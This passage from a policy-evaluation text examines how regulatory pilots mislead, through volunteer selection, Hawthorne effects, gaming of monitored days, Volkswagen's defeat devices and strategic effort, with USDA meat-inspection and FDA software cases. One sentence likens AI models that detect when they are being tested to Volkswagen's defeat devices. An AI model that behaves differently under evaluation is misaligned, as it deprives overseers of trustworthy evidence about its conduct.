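A rule looks better than it is when volunteers were already doing better and the regulator compares final results, as in the accident example, or when they were already improving faster and the regulator compares changes. Even a perfect measurement of the rule's effect on volunteers overstates its benefit to other companies if it helps volunteers more. Selection can also continue after the pilot has begun. Fierce Healthcare's *Small, rural hospitals not using bundled payment models* reports that in the successor to the programme Gupta and colleagues studied, 15% of the first participants dropped out of its inpatient bundles entirely and 44.6% dropped at least one type of treatment. If companies for which a rule works badly leave early, the final results come from the ones it suited. An evaluator can avoid this by counting every company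 that started the pilot.

The opposite errors are also possible. Companies may volunteer because they are in trouble and hope the regulator will help, or, like the hospitals in the first version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, because they are struggling to reduce their costs. Volunteers may also have little left to improve. In the example of the 100 plants, suppose the rule would cut the 20 volunteers' accident rate only from 4 to 3.9, because they already do nearly everything it requires, but would cut the others' rate from 10 to 7. Binding everyone would then reduce the average rate by 2.42 points. A careful evaluation of the volunteers would find a reduction of only 0.1 points, and the regulator might drop a rule that would have prevented many accidents. The raw gap between the volunteers and the others, 6.1 points, would still make the rule look excellent. This problem seems especially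 likely with safety rules, because they help most where practice is worst, and badly run companies have little reason to invite an inspector in.

A regulator has to ask why companies volunteered for a pilot to know whether its results are likely to look too good or too bad. Researchers at Michigan Medicine found that hospitals were more likely to join the voluntary successor programme if Medicare had set them a higher target price. This suggests that they joined for the money and that the programme's savings look larger than they were. If the volunteers had instead come from the worst performers, the regulator should expect the programme to look less effective than it was, at least in a comparison of final results.

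### When choice is useful

When companies choose whether to join a pilot, the results are poor evidence of what a compulsory rule would do. If the rule will stay voluntary, however, the effect on the companies that joined is what the regulator wants to know, as long as the same kind of companies will join later. Letting companies choose can also make a voluntary rule more effective, if those with the most to gain are the ones that join.

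In the first accident example, suppose that cutting a plant's accident rate by one point is worth $100,000 a year and that following the rule costs a plant $50,000. Each volunteer then produces a net benefit of $50,000, or $1 million for all 20. Each of the other plants would produce only $20,000 of safety for the same cost, a loss of $30,000 each and $2.4 million in total. The rule would therefore lose $1.4 million overall if it were compulsory, compared with a gain of $1 million if it were voluntary.

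A voluntary pilot will attract the companies where a rule would do most good only if a company's own gain from joining rises and falls with the public's. A plant that pays its injured workers' costs may well volunteer when the rule would prevent many injuries. If the harm falls on neighbours or customers, the plants where the rule would do most good have no special reason to join. Bundled payment was designed so that hospitals would keep the savings they achieved, which should have helped, but the price they were offered had much more influence on which hospitals joined than the savings they could make.

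Medicare has since made participation mandatory again. In January 2026 it began a five-year programme that covers five kinds of surgery at 741 hospitals in 188 metropolitan areas. *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment and the Future of Hospital Reimbursement* (2024) describes the programme. The American Hospital Association wanted it to be voluntary. According to TechTarget, the association argued that many of the chosen hospitals were too small or too poor to make the necessary investments.

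The objection concerns the weakest point in the case for compulsion. To match the number of hospitals that actually stayed in the joint replacement programme, Einav and colleagues had to add a term for everything that affected the decision besides price and savings. On average, this term amounted to a reluctance to take part worth about $7,700 per operation, many times the $246 that a typical hospital could save, and it varied enormously between hospitals. The estimate is very imprecise. If the reluctance was mere inertia, the figures in the table above hold and compulsion was better. If it reflected real costs, such as new staff and data systems, letting hospitals leave was much better for society than keeping them in. Participation decisions alone cannot show which it was. But the 206 hospitals that left had spent almost two years under the rule, and an audit of their compliance spending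 would have helped greatly to answer the question.

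## Two pilots that relied on volunteers: meat inspection and medical software

Medicare first required hospitals to try bundled payment, so it could compare those that wanted it with those that didn't. Regulators rarely have such data. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) relied on volunteers to test a new way to inspect meat, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on volunteers to test a new way to approve medical software. USDA was still citing its pilot to support new rules in 2026, while FDA concluded that its model was impractical under existing law.

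### Handing carcass inspection to plant staff

Federal law requires government inspectors to examine every carcass in a slaughterhouse. In a traditional chicken plant, about three inspectors from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) stood at fixed places along each line, and each checked up to 35 birds a minute by sight, touch and smell. In June 1997 FSIS announced a project to test other ways of inspecting, asked the public to comment on the design and held public meetings. It named the project the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project, or HIMP. Under HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, companies identify where contamination is likely and control it there, while the government checks that the controls work.

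Under the pilot, plant employees did the first examination and removed diseased or dirty birds. At first, FSIS stationed no inspector at a fixed place on the line. The inspectors' union sued, and in June 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that plant employees could not take over carcass inspection. FSIS then put one inspector back at the end of each chicken line, while another moved around the plant checking samples. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), the pilot cut the number of inspectors on the slaughter floors of 14 chicken and hog plants from 259 to 202.

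FSIS could not require plants to join. Sixteen chicken plants, five hog plants and five turkey plants volunteered and completed the first round of measurements, but no cattle plants volunteered. Managers told GAO that they expected better control of their lines, safer products and higher productivity. Pilot plants could also run their lines faster than other plants, which gave companies a reason to join unrelated to safety. After the first round, five chicken plants, two hog plants and all the turkey plants dropped out, and some managers blamed uncertainty from the court case.

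### The faults GAO found in 2001

A contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, took measurements at the chicken plants before and after the change. At each plant, its veterinarians examined about 2,000 randomly chosen carcasses that government inspectors had already passed and counted the remaining defects. They also tested 300 samples for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Once plant staff had taken over, the contractor repeated the measurements over five or six weeks.

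GAO mainly criticized the pilot for having no control group. If chicken had become cleaner across the whole industry between the two visits, FSIS would have credited the new system. FSIS could have randomly chosen which volunteers got the new system, but officials thought it unfair to leave any out. Managers of two large plants suggested running half of their lines under each system, so that both halves would have the same owners, the same season and much the same birds. FSIS refused because it thought two inspection systems in one plant would be too hard to manage, and both plants left the pilot.

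The volunteer plants also differed from the industry as a whole. Of the country's 186 chicken plants, 11 completed both rounds. They were in seven of the 35 states that produce young chickens and included none of the 13 very small plants. GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed about 125 randomly chosen plants to generalise to the industry with a margin of error of five percentage points. A comparison of two groups could have detected a large effect with fewer plants.

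Most managers told GAO that they had also changed their lines after the first visit, adding brushes, washes or antimicrobial rinses. Rinses usually reduce bacteria, so they could have caused an improvement that seemed to come from the new inspections. FSIS replied that it was testing a whole system, including any changes the plants chose to make. That would be reasonable if the new system had prompted the changes, but plants under the old system could buy rinses too. FSIS did not record what the pilot plants had added, and without a control group it could not tell how many other plants had done the same.

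### Two sets of results from the same pilot

FSIS judged the plants against seven standards. It set the two safety standards, for infected carcasses and visible faeces, at zero. For each of the five quality standards, it ranked the 16 plants by their results under the old system and set the standard at the twelfth-best result. Three-quarters of the volunteers therefore met each quality standard before the system changed. Officials said they wanted most participants to be able to pass.

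The contractor measured 11 plants under the new system, and FSIS's own inspectors collected data at ten of them.

| Standard | Share of carcasses allowed to have the defect | Plants that met it, contractor's data (of 11) | Plants that met it, FSIS's data (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection such as blood poisoning | 0% | 10 | 9 |
| Visible faeces | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Other animal disease | 1.7% | 11 | 9 |
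| Bruises and sores | 52.5% | 11 | 10 |
| Undigested food | 18.6% | 9 | 9 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 80% | 3 | 10 |
| Leftover digestive tissue | 20.8% | 6 | 10 |

In the contractor's data, none of the 11 plants met all seven standards and three met six. In FSIS's data, none of the 10 plants met all seven, but seven plants met six. The two sets of data largely agree on safety and differ mainly on feathers and leftover tissue. FSIS's inspectors had sampled more carcasses over a longer period, which may explain part of the gap, but officials conceded that the gap needed further investigation.

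Only the contractor had measured plants before the change, so its data better show the pilot's effects. *Salmonella* rose at five plants, fell at two and stayed about the same at four. Faecal contamination decreased at four plants and increased at none. Feathers and similar defects increased at seven, though these rarely make anyone ill. GAO judged the results inconclusive. By then FSIS had announced that plants performed better under the new system and that it expected to propose a rule for all chicken plants in 2002.

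Other evidence was just as hard to interpret. At one plant, citations for faecal contamination rose more than twentyfold, while scheduled checks only quadrupled. In a survey of inspectors and veterinarians at the pilot plants, 71% thought the new system was at least as safe as the old one. But most of the inspectors had been promoted as part of the pilot, and 59% of those surveyed thought the lines ran too fast for safety.

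### Two snapshots from more than ten years

FSIS did not propose its poultry rule until January 2012. It relied on a 2011 evaluation that compared 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 similar plants and concluded that the new system was at least as safe. GAO reviewed this work in *Food Safety* (2013) and found that inspectors had recorded for over a decade how well the pilot plants met the standards, but FSIS had analysed only two periods of about two years each, at the beginning and end. Most of the records were on paper at the plants, and officials said compiling them would take too much work.

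The pilot plants had significantly less *Salmonella* than the other plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in 2009 or 2010. Officials could not tell GAO how many plants the samples came from each year. FSIS never evaluated the five turkey plants, because five were too few, yet the rule also covered turkeys.

The cost estimates had an even weaker basis. FSIS took the costs that 12 chicken plants had reported in a 2001 survey and applied them to all 335 young chicken and turkey plants operating in 2012. Officials told GAO that newer figures were hard to get because companies treated them as proprietary. They also said costs had barely changed but offered no documents to support this.

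The samples were small partly because FSIS had agreed with the inspectors' union in May 1999 to limit the pilot to 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. It could not have expanded the hog pilot even if more plants had volunteered. GAO later reported that FSIS, in its final poultry rule of August 2014, disclosed the sources of the cost figures and dropped a proposal for faster chicken lines.

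### Five hog plants against 21 others

FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) compared the five hog plants in the pilot with 21 others that had similar volume, line speed and days of operation. In a national survey in 2010 and 2011, 0.69% of samples from the pilot plants contained *Salmonella*, compared with 1.35% at the 21 similar plants and 3.05% at all 147 surveyed plants outside the pilot.

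The gap between 0.69% and 3.05% is far too large to be chance, but it includes selection bias. Comparing the pilot plants with similar ones removes nearly three-quarters of the gap, and the remainder could easily be chance. FSIS attributed this uncertainty to the small number of samples. A sample too small to confirm that the pilot plants had half as much *Salmonella* would probably also have failed to show it if they had more by a similar margin.

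Results on the other measures were mixed. From 2006 to 2010, pilot plants broke sanitation and safety rules 1.2 times as often as the comparison plants. In 2012 and 2013, after FSIS had changed its recording system, the comparison plants broke them 1.1 times as often as the pilot plants. The pilot's best result was for drug and chemical residues. In the later period, 0.15% of samples from pilot plants had illegal levels, compared with 0.76% from the comparison plants, although this may partly depend on which farms supplied them. FSIS also counted the larger number of inspections at pilot plants as a benefit of the new system, assuming that more inspections mean safer meat.

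FSIS concluded that it had no reason to end the pilot, which was a modest and fair claim. But a spokesperson told Food Safety News at the time that the agency would need further analysis, including a risk assessment, to decide whether to extend the system to other plants. USDA's inspector general had also criticised the oversight of the pilot. According to Meat+Poultry, a trade magazine, three of the five pilot plants were among the ten hog plants with the most citations, including the one at the top, though the raw count probably exaggerates the problem because the pilot plants were large and inspectors checked them more often.

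### From the hog pilot to faster lines

In October 2019 FSIS drew on the pilot to create an optional inspection system for hog plants, and removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants that adopted it. A 2019 risk assessment had concluded that moving inspectors off the line was unlikely to increase *Salmonella*. A union of meat workers sued, and in March 2021 a federal court restored the speed limit because FSIS had asked for comments on worker safety and then ignored them.

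FSIS then ran another voluntary trial. Between March and August 2022, it let six plants operate at maximum speeds ranging from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. Plants could apply only if the federal workplace safety agency had not cited them in the previous three years and was not inspecting them. This was a sensible precaution, but it excluded recently cited plants from a trial about injuries.

The first data were too limited to judge the effect on workers, so FSIS changed the terms in 2024 to collect more. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then studied 574 workers and published their results in January 2025. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) reports that faster lines raised the risk of muscle and joint injury at one plant and reduced it or made no difference at the other five. The number of pieces each worker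 handled per minute mattered more than line speed, and a plant could keep that number down by adding staff.

On that basis FSIS proposed in February 2026 to remove the speed limit again. The study supports the idea that a plant can run faster without hurting more people if it hires enough workers, but the proposal does not require plants to do so. It would also end their duty to attest each year that they monitor working conditions, because FSIS says worker safety is outside its legal authority. FSIS estimates the net benefit at about $253 million a year, and nearly all the benefits would go to the industry.

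The food safety evidence has a gap that FSIS could probably fill from its own files. The agency compared the six plants with traditional ones from May 2020 to June 2021, and again from the start of each plant's waiver to February 2025. The six had much lower rates of general sanitation violations both times (0.31% against 5.94%, then 0.73% against 5.86%), but they could exceed the old speed limit in both periods. FSIS left out the eight months or more in between, when the court's ruling held the same plants to 1,106 hogs an hour. Those months would provide the closest comparison for judging the effect of faster lines.

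The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) objected that the proposal uses a vague test of whether a plant has its process under control, and that hog plants face no performance standard for *Salmonella*. FSIS has proposed chicken lines of up to 175 birds a minute in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*. Since July 20, 2026, a separate FSIS final rule has let plant staff under the new hog system sort without cutting into lymph nodes or feeling the organs. The National Provisioner, another trade magazine, reports that FSIS thinks looking is enough and that cutting less may reduce the spread of germs.

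### Certifying software companies instead of software

FDA normally reviews medical devices one at a time, under a system that Congress set up in 1976. Software makers update their products far more often than that system was designed to handle. In July 2017 FDA launched a precertification pilot, in which it would first appraise a company, including how it writes, tests and repairs software. A company that passed would get a shorter review of each product and would keep monitoring how its products performed in use.

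FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why only nine companies took part. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act and its regulations, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies. Agencies can still run larger pilots, but the approval requirement makes them slower to start. It mostly affects identical questions, which an agency needs to compare companies.

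FDA worked with the nine companies to refine its method of appraising companies. It first tried the method on old applications, replacing some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, but summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered.

The next test had a better design than the meat pilot because each product would serve as its own comparison. When a participant applied to sell a new kind of device, FDA would decide the application in the usual way. It would also put together a mock application from the company's appraisal and a shorter product review, and check whether that would have been enough to judge the device safe and effective. But the test could show only whether the two kinds of review agreed, not whether the software harmed fewer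 patients.

Few devices reached this test. FDA had only nine companies to draw on, and it had limited the test to one approval route, for new kinds of device. Approving a device by that route also creates requirements for later devices of the same kind from any company, so FDA could not keep the effects of an experimental approval inside the pilot.

FDA could only require the companies to provide information that was already legally required. The companies volunteered a good deal more, but in such different forms that FDA struggled to build a consistent method from it. FDA had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid narrowing the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. The nuclear regulator had at least set its criteria before its pilot began.

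FDA concluded that the model was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It said that fast-changing devices could benefit from a new approach, but that this would need new legislation. The legal obstacles were real, but the pilot produced almost no evidence on whether the model would make devices safer. The most useful finding, which went against the original idea, was that an appraisal of the company could not replace checks on the clinical performance and cybersecurity of every moderate-risk product. This would probably be at least as true of other companies, because FDA had looked for participants with a strong record on quality.

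### How the pilots did on the four questions

| Question | Meat inspection | Medical software |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies and inspectors carry it out? | Yes, at the plants that stayed | Appraisals yes, approvals based on them no |
| What does it cost? | Largely unknown | No estimate |
| Does it work for those that tried it? | Unclear for chickens, no clear harm for hogs | Too few devices to tell |
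| Would it work for everyone? | Unknown | Unknown |

The meat pilot showed that plant staff could sort carcasses with fewer inspectors on the line, but it provided much less evidence about cost. In 2013 GAO found that FSIS had not collected data on the hog pilot's total cost to the agency or on changes in the number of inspectors at the hog plants.

The new poultry and hog systems are optional, but FSIS expected most chicken and turkey plants to switch, far more than had been in the pilot. The volunteers' results may not be a fair guide, because many of the plants that switch may differ from the volunteers.

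### The case for relying on volunteers

USDA told GAO that it is hard to run this kind of experiment without volunteers, and GAO agreed that FSIS had to rely on them because it could not compel plants to join. FDA was in a similar position with its nine companies. Volunteers also showed officials information they could have kept private. FDA, for example, learned more from the measurements companies use to manage their software than from their written procedures.

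The need for volunteers explains why the plants were unlike the rest of the industry, but not why FSIS failed to record which plants had added rinses, left most of its records unanalysed or reused the costs of 12 plants, or why FDA began without criteria. FSIS could also have created a control group by drawing lots to decide which half of the volunteers would start a year later, which would have largely answered its worry about fairness. With eight chicken plants in each half, it could have detected only a large difference, but it would still have learned more than it could without a control group. Australia also relied on volunteers for its meat pilot, and compared three of them with three plants that kept their government inspectors.

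## Companies that behave differently because a trial is running

If FSIS had randomly split its volunteer chicken plants into two groups, it would have had similar groups to compare. But every plant would still have known that it was in a trial and that the agency would use the results to write a rule. Knowing either fact can change how a company works, and the change may end when the trial does.

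### The Hawthorne effect

A Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that happens because people or companies know that somebody is studying them. Its size is the difference between a company's result under a rule when it knows about the study and the result it would have had under the same rule if it had not known. Attention that continues under the final rule does not count. If a regulator inspects factories every week in a pilot and will keep doing so afterwards, any extra care the inspections produce is part of what the rule does. The results mislead when the attention stops, for example when a contractor's vets count defects for five weeks and then leave.

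Companies in the comparison group know about the study too. They may work harder so as not to look worse than the companies under the new rule. Evaluators call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The gap that the regulator measures between the two groups is then

measured gap = T + A − B

where T is the rule's true effect, A is the change that the study causes among companies under the rule, and B is the change that it causes in the comparison group.

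Suppose a rule raises the share of safety requirements that companies meet by 5 percentage points. If being studied raises that share by another 4 points in both groups, the measured gap between them is still 5. If it does so only among companies under the rule, the gap is 9. If those companies gain the same 4 points but rivalry raises the comparison group's share by 7, the gap is 2, and the rule looks weaker than it is.

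### What happened at the Hawthorne factory

The effect is named after the Hawthorne works, a Western Electric telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers from the company and the National Research Council, a US scientific body, varied the lighting in three departments where women assembled switches and wound coils of wire, to see whether better light raised output. In one room the engineers raised the artificial light to as much as nine times its original level. In the last phase they blacked out the windows and, for a single day, dimmed the lamps to about a third of that level. Textbooks later reported that output rose with every change, even when the engineers brought back the poor light.

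Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars thought they were lost. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The first year's results fit the popular account. Output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level and fell back after the engineers stopped experimenting in April. In the second round, however, the engineers changed the light in only one room, and output rose in the other two as well. Output fell in all three rooms that summer, which suggests that the drop was seasonal.

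The supposed jump in output after each change has a similar explanation. The engineers changed the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each new level of light began on a Monday. Output rose just as sharply from Saturday to Monday when they hadn't changed the lamps.

Levitt and List called the textbook accounts "entirely fictional", but found faint signs of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher while the experiments were running, but the difference disappeared when they allowed for how each room's output varied from month to month. Workers also responded a little more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to changes in daylight, but a typical change in artificial light moved output by less than 1%.

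A regulator can't subtract a standard Hawthorne effect from the results of a pilot, because the effect may be large in one trial and absent in another. The legend also shows why comparisons matter, since checking the records from the other two rooms would have disproved it at any time.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

Companies and local governments often have more at stake than the women at Hawthorne did, and their responses to air pollution monitoring have been measured well. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA uses ground monitors to judge whether each county's air meets national limits. In a county that breaks them, factories face stricter permits, and the local government can lose federal money for roads. In the early 1990s, a site monitoring fine particles cost about $21,000 a year to run if it measured every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured daily. Because of the cost, the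 EPA let many sites measure only every sixth day, and it published the calendar in advance.

Satellites record pollution on the other five days as well. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite readings around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013, and found 1.6% more particles in the air on unmonitored days. That is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle, so the calendar is the likely cause, and several checks support this:

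- There was no gap around sites that measured every day.
- There was none around more than 800 sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit.
- Where officials closed a monitor, the gap disappeared. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running and hardly changed on the others.

The last check also shows that the gap arose because polluters emitted less on monitored days and did not make up for it on other days. The monitors therefore recorded cleaner air than usual.

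The gap varied with the county's pollution in the previous month. It was almost zero when the air had been clean and exceeded 7% when pollution had been above the annual limit. Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this alone, because the limit applies to the whole county and factories rarely see the latest readings. Local governments do see them, and they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. But the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain only part of the gap.

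This behaviour differs from the Hawthorne effect because the counties were avoiding a penalty. A pilot with a pass mark can produce the same pattern. Companies far above the mark have little reason to change anything for the inspectors, while those close to it may make an effort on the days when their results count towards it.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, also found a gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Near sites that measured every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when the monitor was off, whereas Zou had found no significant gap at such sites. For sites on the six-day calendar, the inspector general's analysis was inconclusive. The two studies used different years and methods, which may explain the disagreement.

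The inspector general also found that pollution near daily monitors was 4% higher when they were off. This is harder to interpret, because a daily monitor is off only when something interrupts it, and the cause, such as a wildfire, may also make the air dirty. The office stressed that it had not shown deliberate evasion at any particular site. Still, among the sites with dirtier air on unmonitored days, 18% would have broken the limits instead of meeting them if the official figures had included the difference.

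The EPA has agreed to give the calendar only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. That will not help where companies can see the readings in real time. In 2017 Texas sent one company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a national news organisation alleged that the company used the data to time its emissions. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants the same access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a plant was adjusting its operations to stay within the limits.

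Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while a test lasted, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that the company admitted fitting the software to nearly half a million vehicles. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists the affected model years as 2009 to 2015. Regulators discovered the software only after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

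Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed laboratory emissions tests even if regulators had picked them at random and tested each one perfectly, because the cars' software fully applied the emissions controls only during those tests. AI models that detect when they are being tested pose a similar problem.

### When companies expect the regulator to use the results

Results can mislead even if every company is honest and none tries to influence the regulator. Chemla and Hennessy (2016) show this with a mathematical model in *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*.

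In the model, a very large number of companies decide how much to invest in equipment under a limit on pollution. Every company would gain from a looser limit, but the gain differs between industries, and the government does not know how large it is. The gain determines how much extra investment a looser limit would bring, so the government tries to measure it by running a trial that randomly gives some companies a looser limit and others a tighter one. After the trial, it chooses one limit for all companies.

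Chemla and Hennessy assume away the usual problems. No company can choose its group or escape it. Companies are rational and anonymous, so they have no wish to please the researchers or beat a rival. Each is also too small to affect the result, so strategic effort would be pointless. Everyone knows what the government wants to achieve. The trial still goes wrong, in five steps:

1. Equipment that a company buys during the trial will still be running afterwards, so its value depends partly on the later limit.
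2. If the government will act on the results, the later limit depends on what the trial finds.
3. Each company can partly predict that finding. It knows its own gain from a looser limit, and other companies in its industry have the same gain.
4. The company therefore bases its investment on the limit it expects later as well as the one it faces now.
5. The government measures this investment and treats it as a response to the trial limit alone.

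If the government cannot change the limit, or would ignore the results, companies have no reason to change their behavior to influence it, and the trial measures what it should. The evidence is therefore free of this distortion only when the government will not use it to set the limit.

The error can be large. In one of their numerical examples, the government temporarily loosens the limit for everybody but prefers cleaner air, so it will make the change permanent only if companies gain little from it. An industry with a lot to gain expects the government to tighten the limit again, so it invests cautiously. An analyst who ignored this would estimate the industry's gain at 60% of its true value. In their example of a randomised trial, the estimate is 70% of the true value.

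Random assignment doesn't necessarily fix this, even though both groups face the same uncertain future. Chemla and Hennessy prove that the effects of the groups' expectations, A and B in the formula above, are sure to cancel only under strict conditions: the cost of expanding must rise with the square of the investment, there must be no fixed costs, and companies must be able to sell equipment for what they paid.

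When companies invest only above a fixed threshold, their expectations about later rules can hide a limit's effect. Suppose a furnace costs 7 million. During a trial it is worth 8 million to companies under the looser limit and 6 million to companies under the tighter one, so only the first group buys it. If all the companies expect a tight limit after the trial, and this lowers the furnace's value by 2 million for everyone, it is worth 6 million to the first group and 4 million to the second, so nobody buys it. The analyst finds no difference between the groups and concludes that the limit has no effect on investment.

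Sometimes even an analyst who understands this problem can't correct for it. If the companies with the most to gain are also the most convinced that the government will tighten the limit, they may invest no more than companies with a moderate gain. The analyst then can't tell from the level of investment whether a company's gain is large or moderate, even with more data of the same kind.

A trial's length can also affect how companies behave. Legal Planet's *Regulatory Field Experiments?*, a short post on an environmental law blog, points out that companies that expect an experiment to last three months may wait it out or act "nice" until it ends. If they expected the rule to be permanent, they might move to an area with weaker rules, and a three-month pilot would miss the effects of those moves.

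These results come from a model, so they show that the distortion can happen but give little indication of how large it is in practice. Chemla and Hennessy do not claim that it is universal, but they expect it to grow as the link between trials and rules gets tighter. One of their real cases is an American trial that lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share will fall) for a third of the shares in a large index. The regulator later lifted the restriction generally. They argue that traders' expectations of the later rule must have influenced prices and trading during the trial, but they do not measure by how much.

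Chemla and Hennessy suggest several remedies. The regulator can make the trial long enough that most of the return on a company's decisions arrives before it ends, or it can focus on decisions that pay off quickly. It can rely on evidence from another country or on older evidence, which may be less relevant but which companies had less reason to distort. It can promise participants that the resulting rule will never apply to them. It can also avoid telling them that the trial will inform a rule, although Chemla and Hennessy note that this raises ethical concerns.

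Not all of these remedies suit co-design. Nobody can hide the purpose of a trial from companies that helped write the rule. In an industry with 50 companies, permanently exempting the participants would leave a large gap in the rule's coverage, and the exempt companies would still compete with the others. A long trial is more practical, and the chicken pilot was well designed in this respect. It ran for more than ten years, long enough for a plant to treat the new system as nearly permanent when it bought equipment.

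### Paying for a good result

Chemla and Hennessy assume that each company is too small to affect the outcome. That assumption fails in a pilot with five hog plants or nine software companies, where each participant's results matter. These companies have a reason to deliberately do better or worse to influence the final rule, which is called strategic effort.

Suppose a regulator is testing a lighter rule and will adopt it if the pilot goes well. The rule would be worth 50 million to one of the companies taking part. By spending an extra 2 million on maintenance and supervision during the pilot, the company can raise the chance of adoption by ten percentage points. Ten per cent of 50 million is 5 million, so the company gains 3 million on average. In general, the effort pays if

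increase in the chance of adoption × value of the rule > cost of the effort

so here anything above four points would be enough. Once the regulator has decided, further spending buys no influence, and the company stops.

This can seriously distort the evidence. Suppose the company had 4 accidents per million hours worked under the old rule and has 3 during the pilot. With its normal spending it would have had 4.2, because the lighter rule is slightly less safe. The regulator sees accidents fall by a quarter and adopts a rule that will increase them once spending returns to normal. An audit of the figures would not reveal the problem, because the company reported them all accurately.

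The six plants in USDA's trial of faster hog lines stood to gain from a higher speed limit if injuries stayed low, and they could keep injuries down by adding staff. Nothing suggests that any of them did so because of the trial, but the rule FSIS then proposed would let them cut staff later.

Strategic effort should be weaker when a pilot has many participants. If each of 100 companies can raise the chance of adoption by only half a percentage point, a company would spend 2 million for an expected benefit of 250,000, so each would prefer to let the others pay. But if all 100 made the effort, the chance would rise by 50 percentage points, and each would gain an expected 25 million for its 2 million. A trade association could organise that, and one is often already involved in co-design.

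### When a company wants the rule to fail

By the same arithmetic, a company can gain from doing badly in a pilot. Suppose the pilot tests a stricter rule that would cost the company 50 million. If doing badly costs it 1 million in disruption and lowers the chance of adoption by ten points, it saves an expected 5 million and comes out 4 million ahead. It could give the work to inexperienced staff, pick the most expensive way of complying, or let small problems drag on. Having more accidents would be unwise, since they would hurt the company and might convince the regulator that a strict rule is necessary. Deliberate failure is therefore more likely to show up as high costs and delays, and a regulator should be especially careful with cost figures from companies that oppose the rule.

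A company that likes a rule may also perform worse on purpose if the regulator will use the results to decide how strict the rule should be. In the chicken pilot, FSIS based the quality standards on the volunteers' first results, so a plant that knew this beforehand would have had a reason to do badly in that round and get an easier standard.

Companies in the comparison group can also influence the result, but their best strategy is the opposite of the one for companies under the rule.

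| What the company wants | If it is under the rule | If it is in the comparison group | How the rule looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator adopts the rule | Does better than usual | Does worse than usual | Too good |
| The regulator rejects the rule | Does worse than usual | Does better than usual | Too bad |

Strategic effort is harder to remove than a Hawthorne effect, in which both groups try harder because somebody is watching and the comparison removes at least part of the change. Companies that want the same decision about the rule push the measured gap in the same direction, whichever group they are in. For example, if the true effect is 5 points, companies under the rule raise their results by 3 more and the comparison group lowers its results by 2, the measured gap is 10 points. The error would be smaller in an industry divided over the rule, because some of the efforts would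 offset each other.

A comparison company that does unusually well may be acting out of rivalry or trying to defeat the rule, and its results will look the same in either case. The regulator could tell the difference by credibly promising some comparison companies that their results would not affect the rule. Effort meant to defeat the rule should then disappear, while effort driven by rivalry should continue.

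### Policy trials in China

Local governments in China provide evidence of strategic effort on a very large scale. Chinese ministries often try out a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 of these trials from 19,812 government documents. The trials were begun by 98 central ministries and commissions between 1980 and 2020, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to farm insurance, and about 54% of the policies went national.

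The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the trials, wants the sites to be representative. But in 80.7% of the trials, the places that took part were richer on average than those that did not, measured by economic output per person in the year before. In about half of the trials, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when it let local governments volunteer.

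Local officials had a career incentive to join trials that were likely to succeed. Taking part in a successful trial was associated with a 22% higher probability of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not. Personal connections also affected where trials were held. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry placed about 29% more trials there.

Wang and Yang then examined how officials' spending changed when their county joined a trial. They compared the change in spending on the subject of the trial with the change in the county's other spending, and with the same changes in counties outside the trial. Joining raised spending on the subject by about 5%, and by more where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, counties that had not been in the trial did not increase their spending on it.

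Setup costs could explain the extra money, but its link with promotion prospects suggests that ambition played a part. Either way, the trial tested a better-funded policy than the one the country got, so the reason makes little difference to the ministry reading the results.

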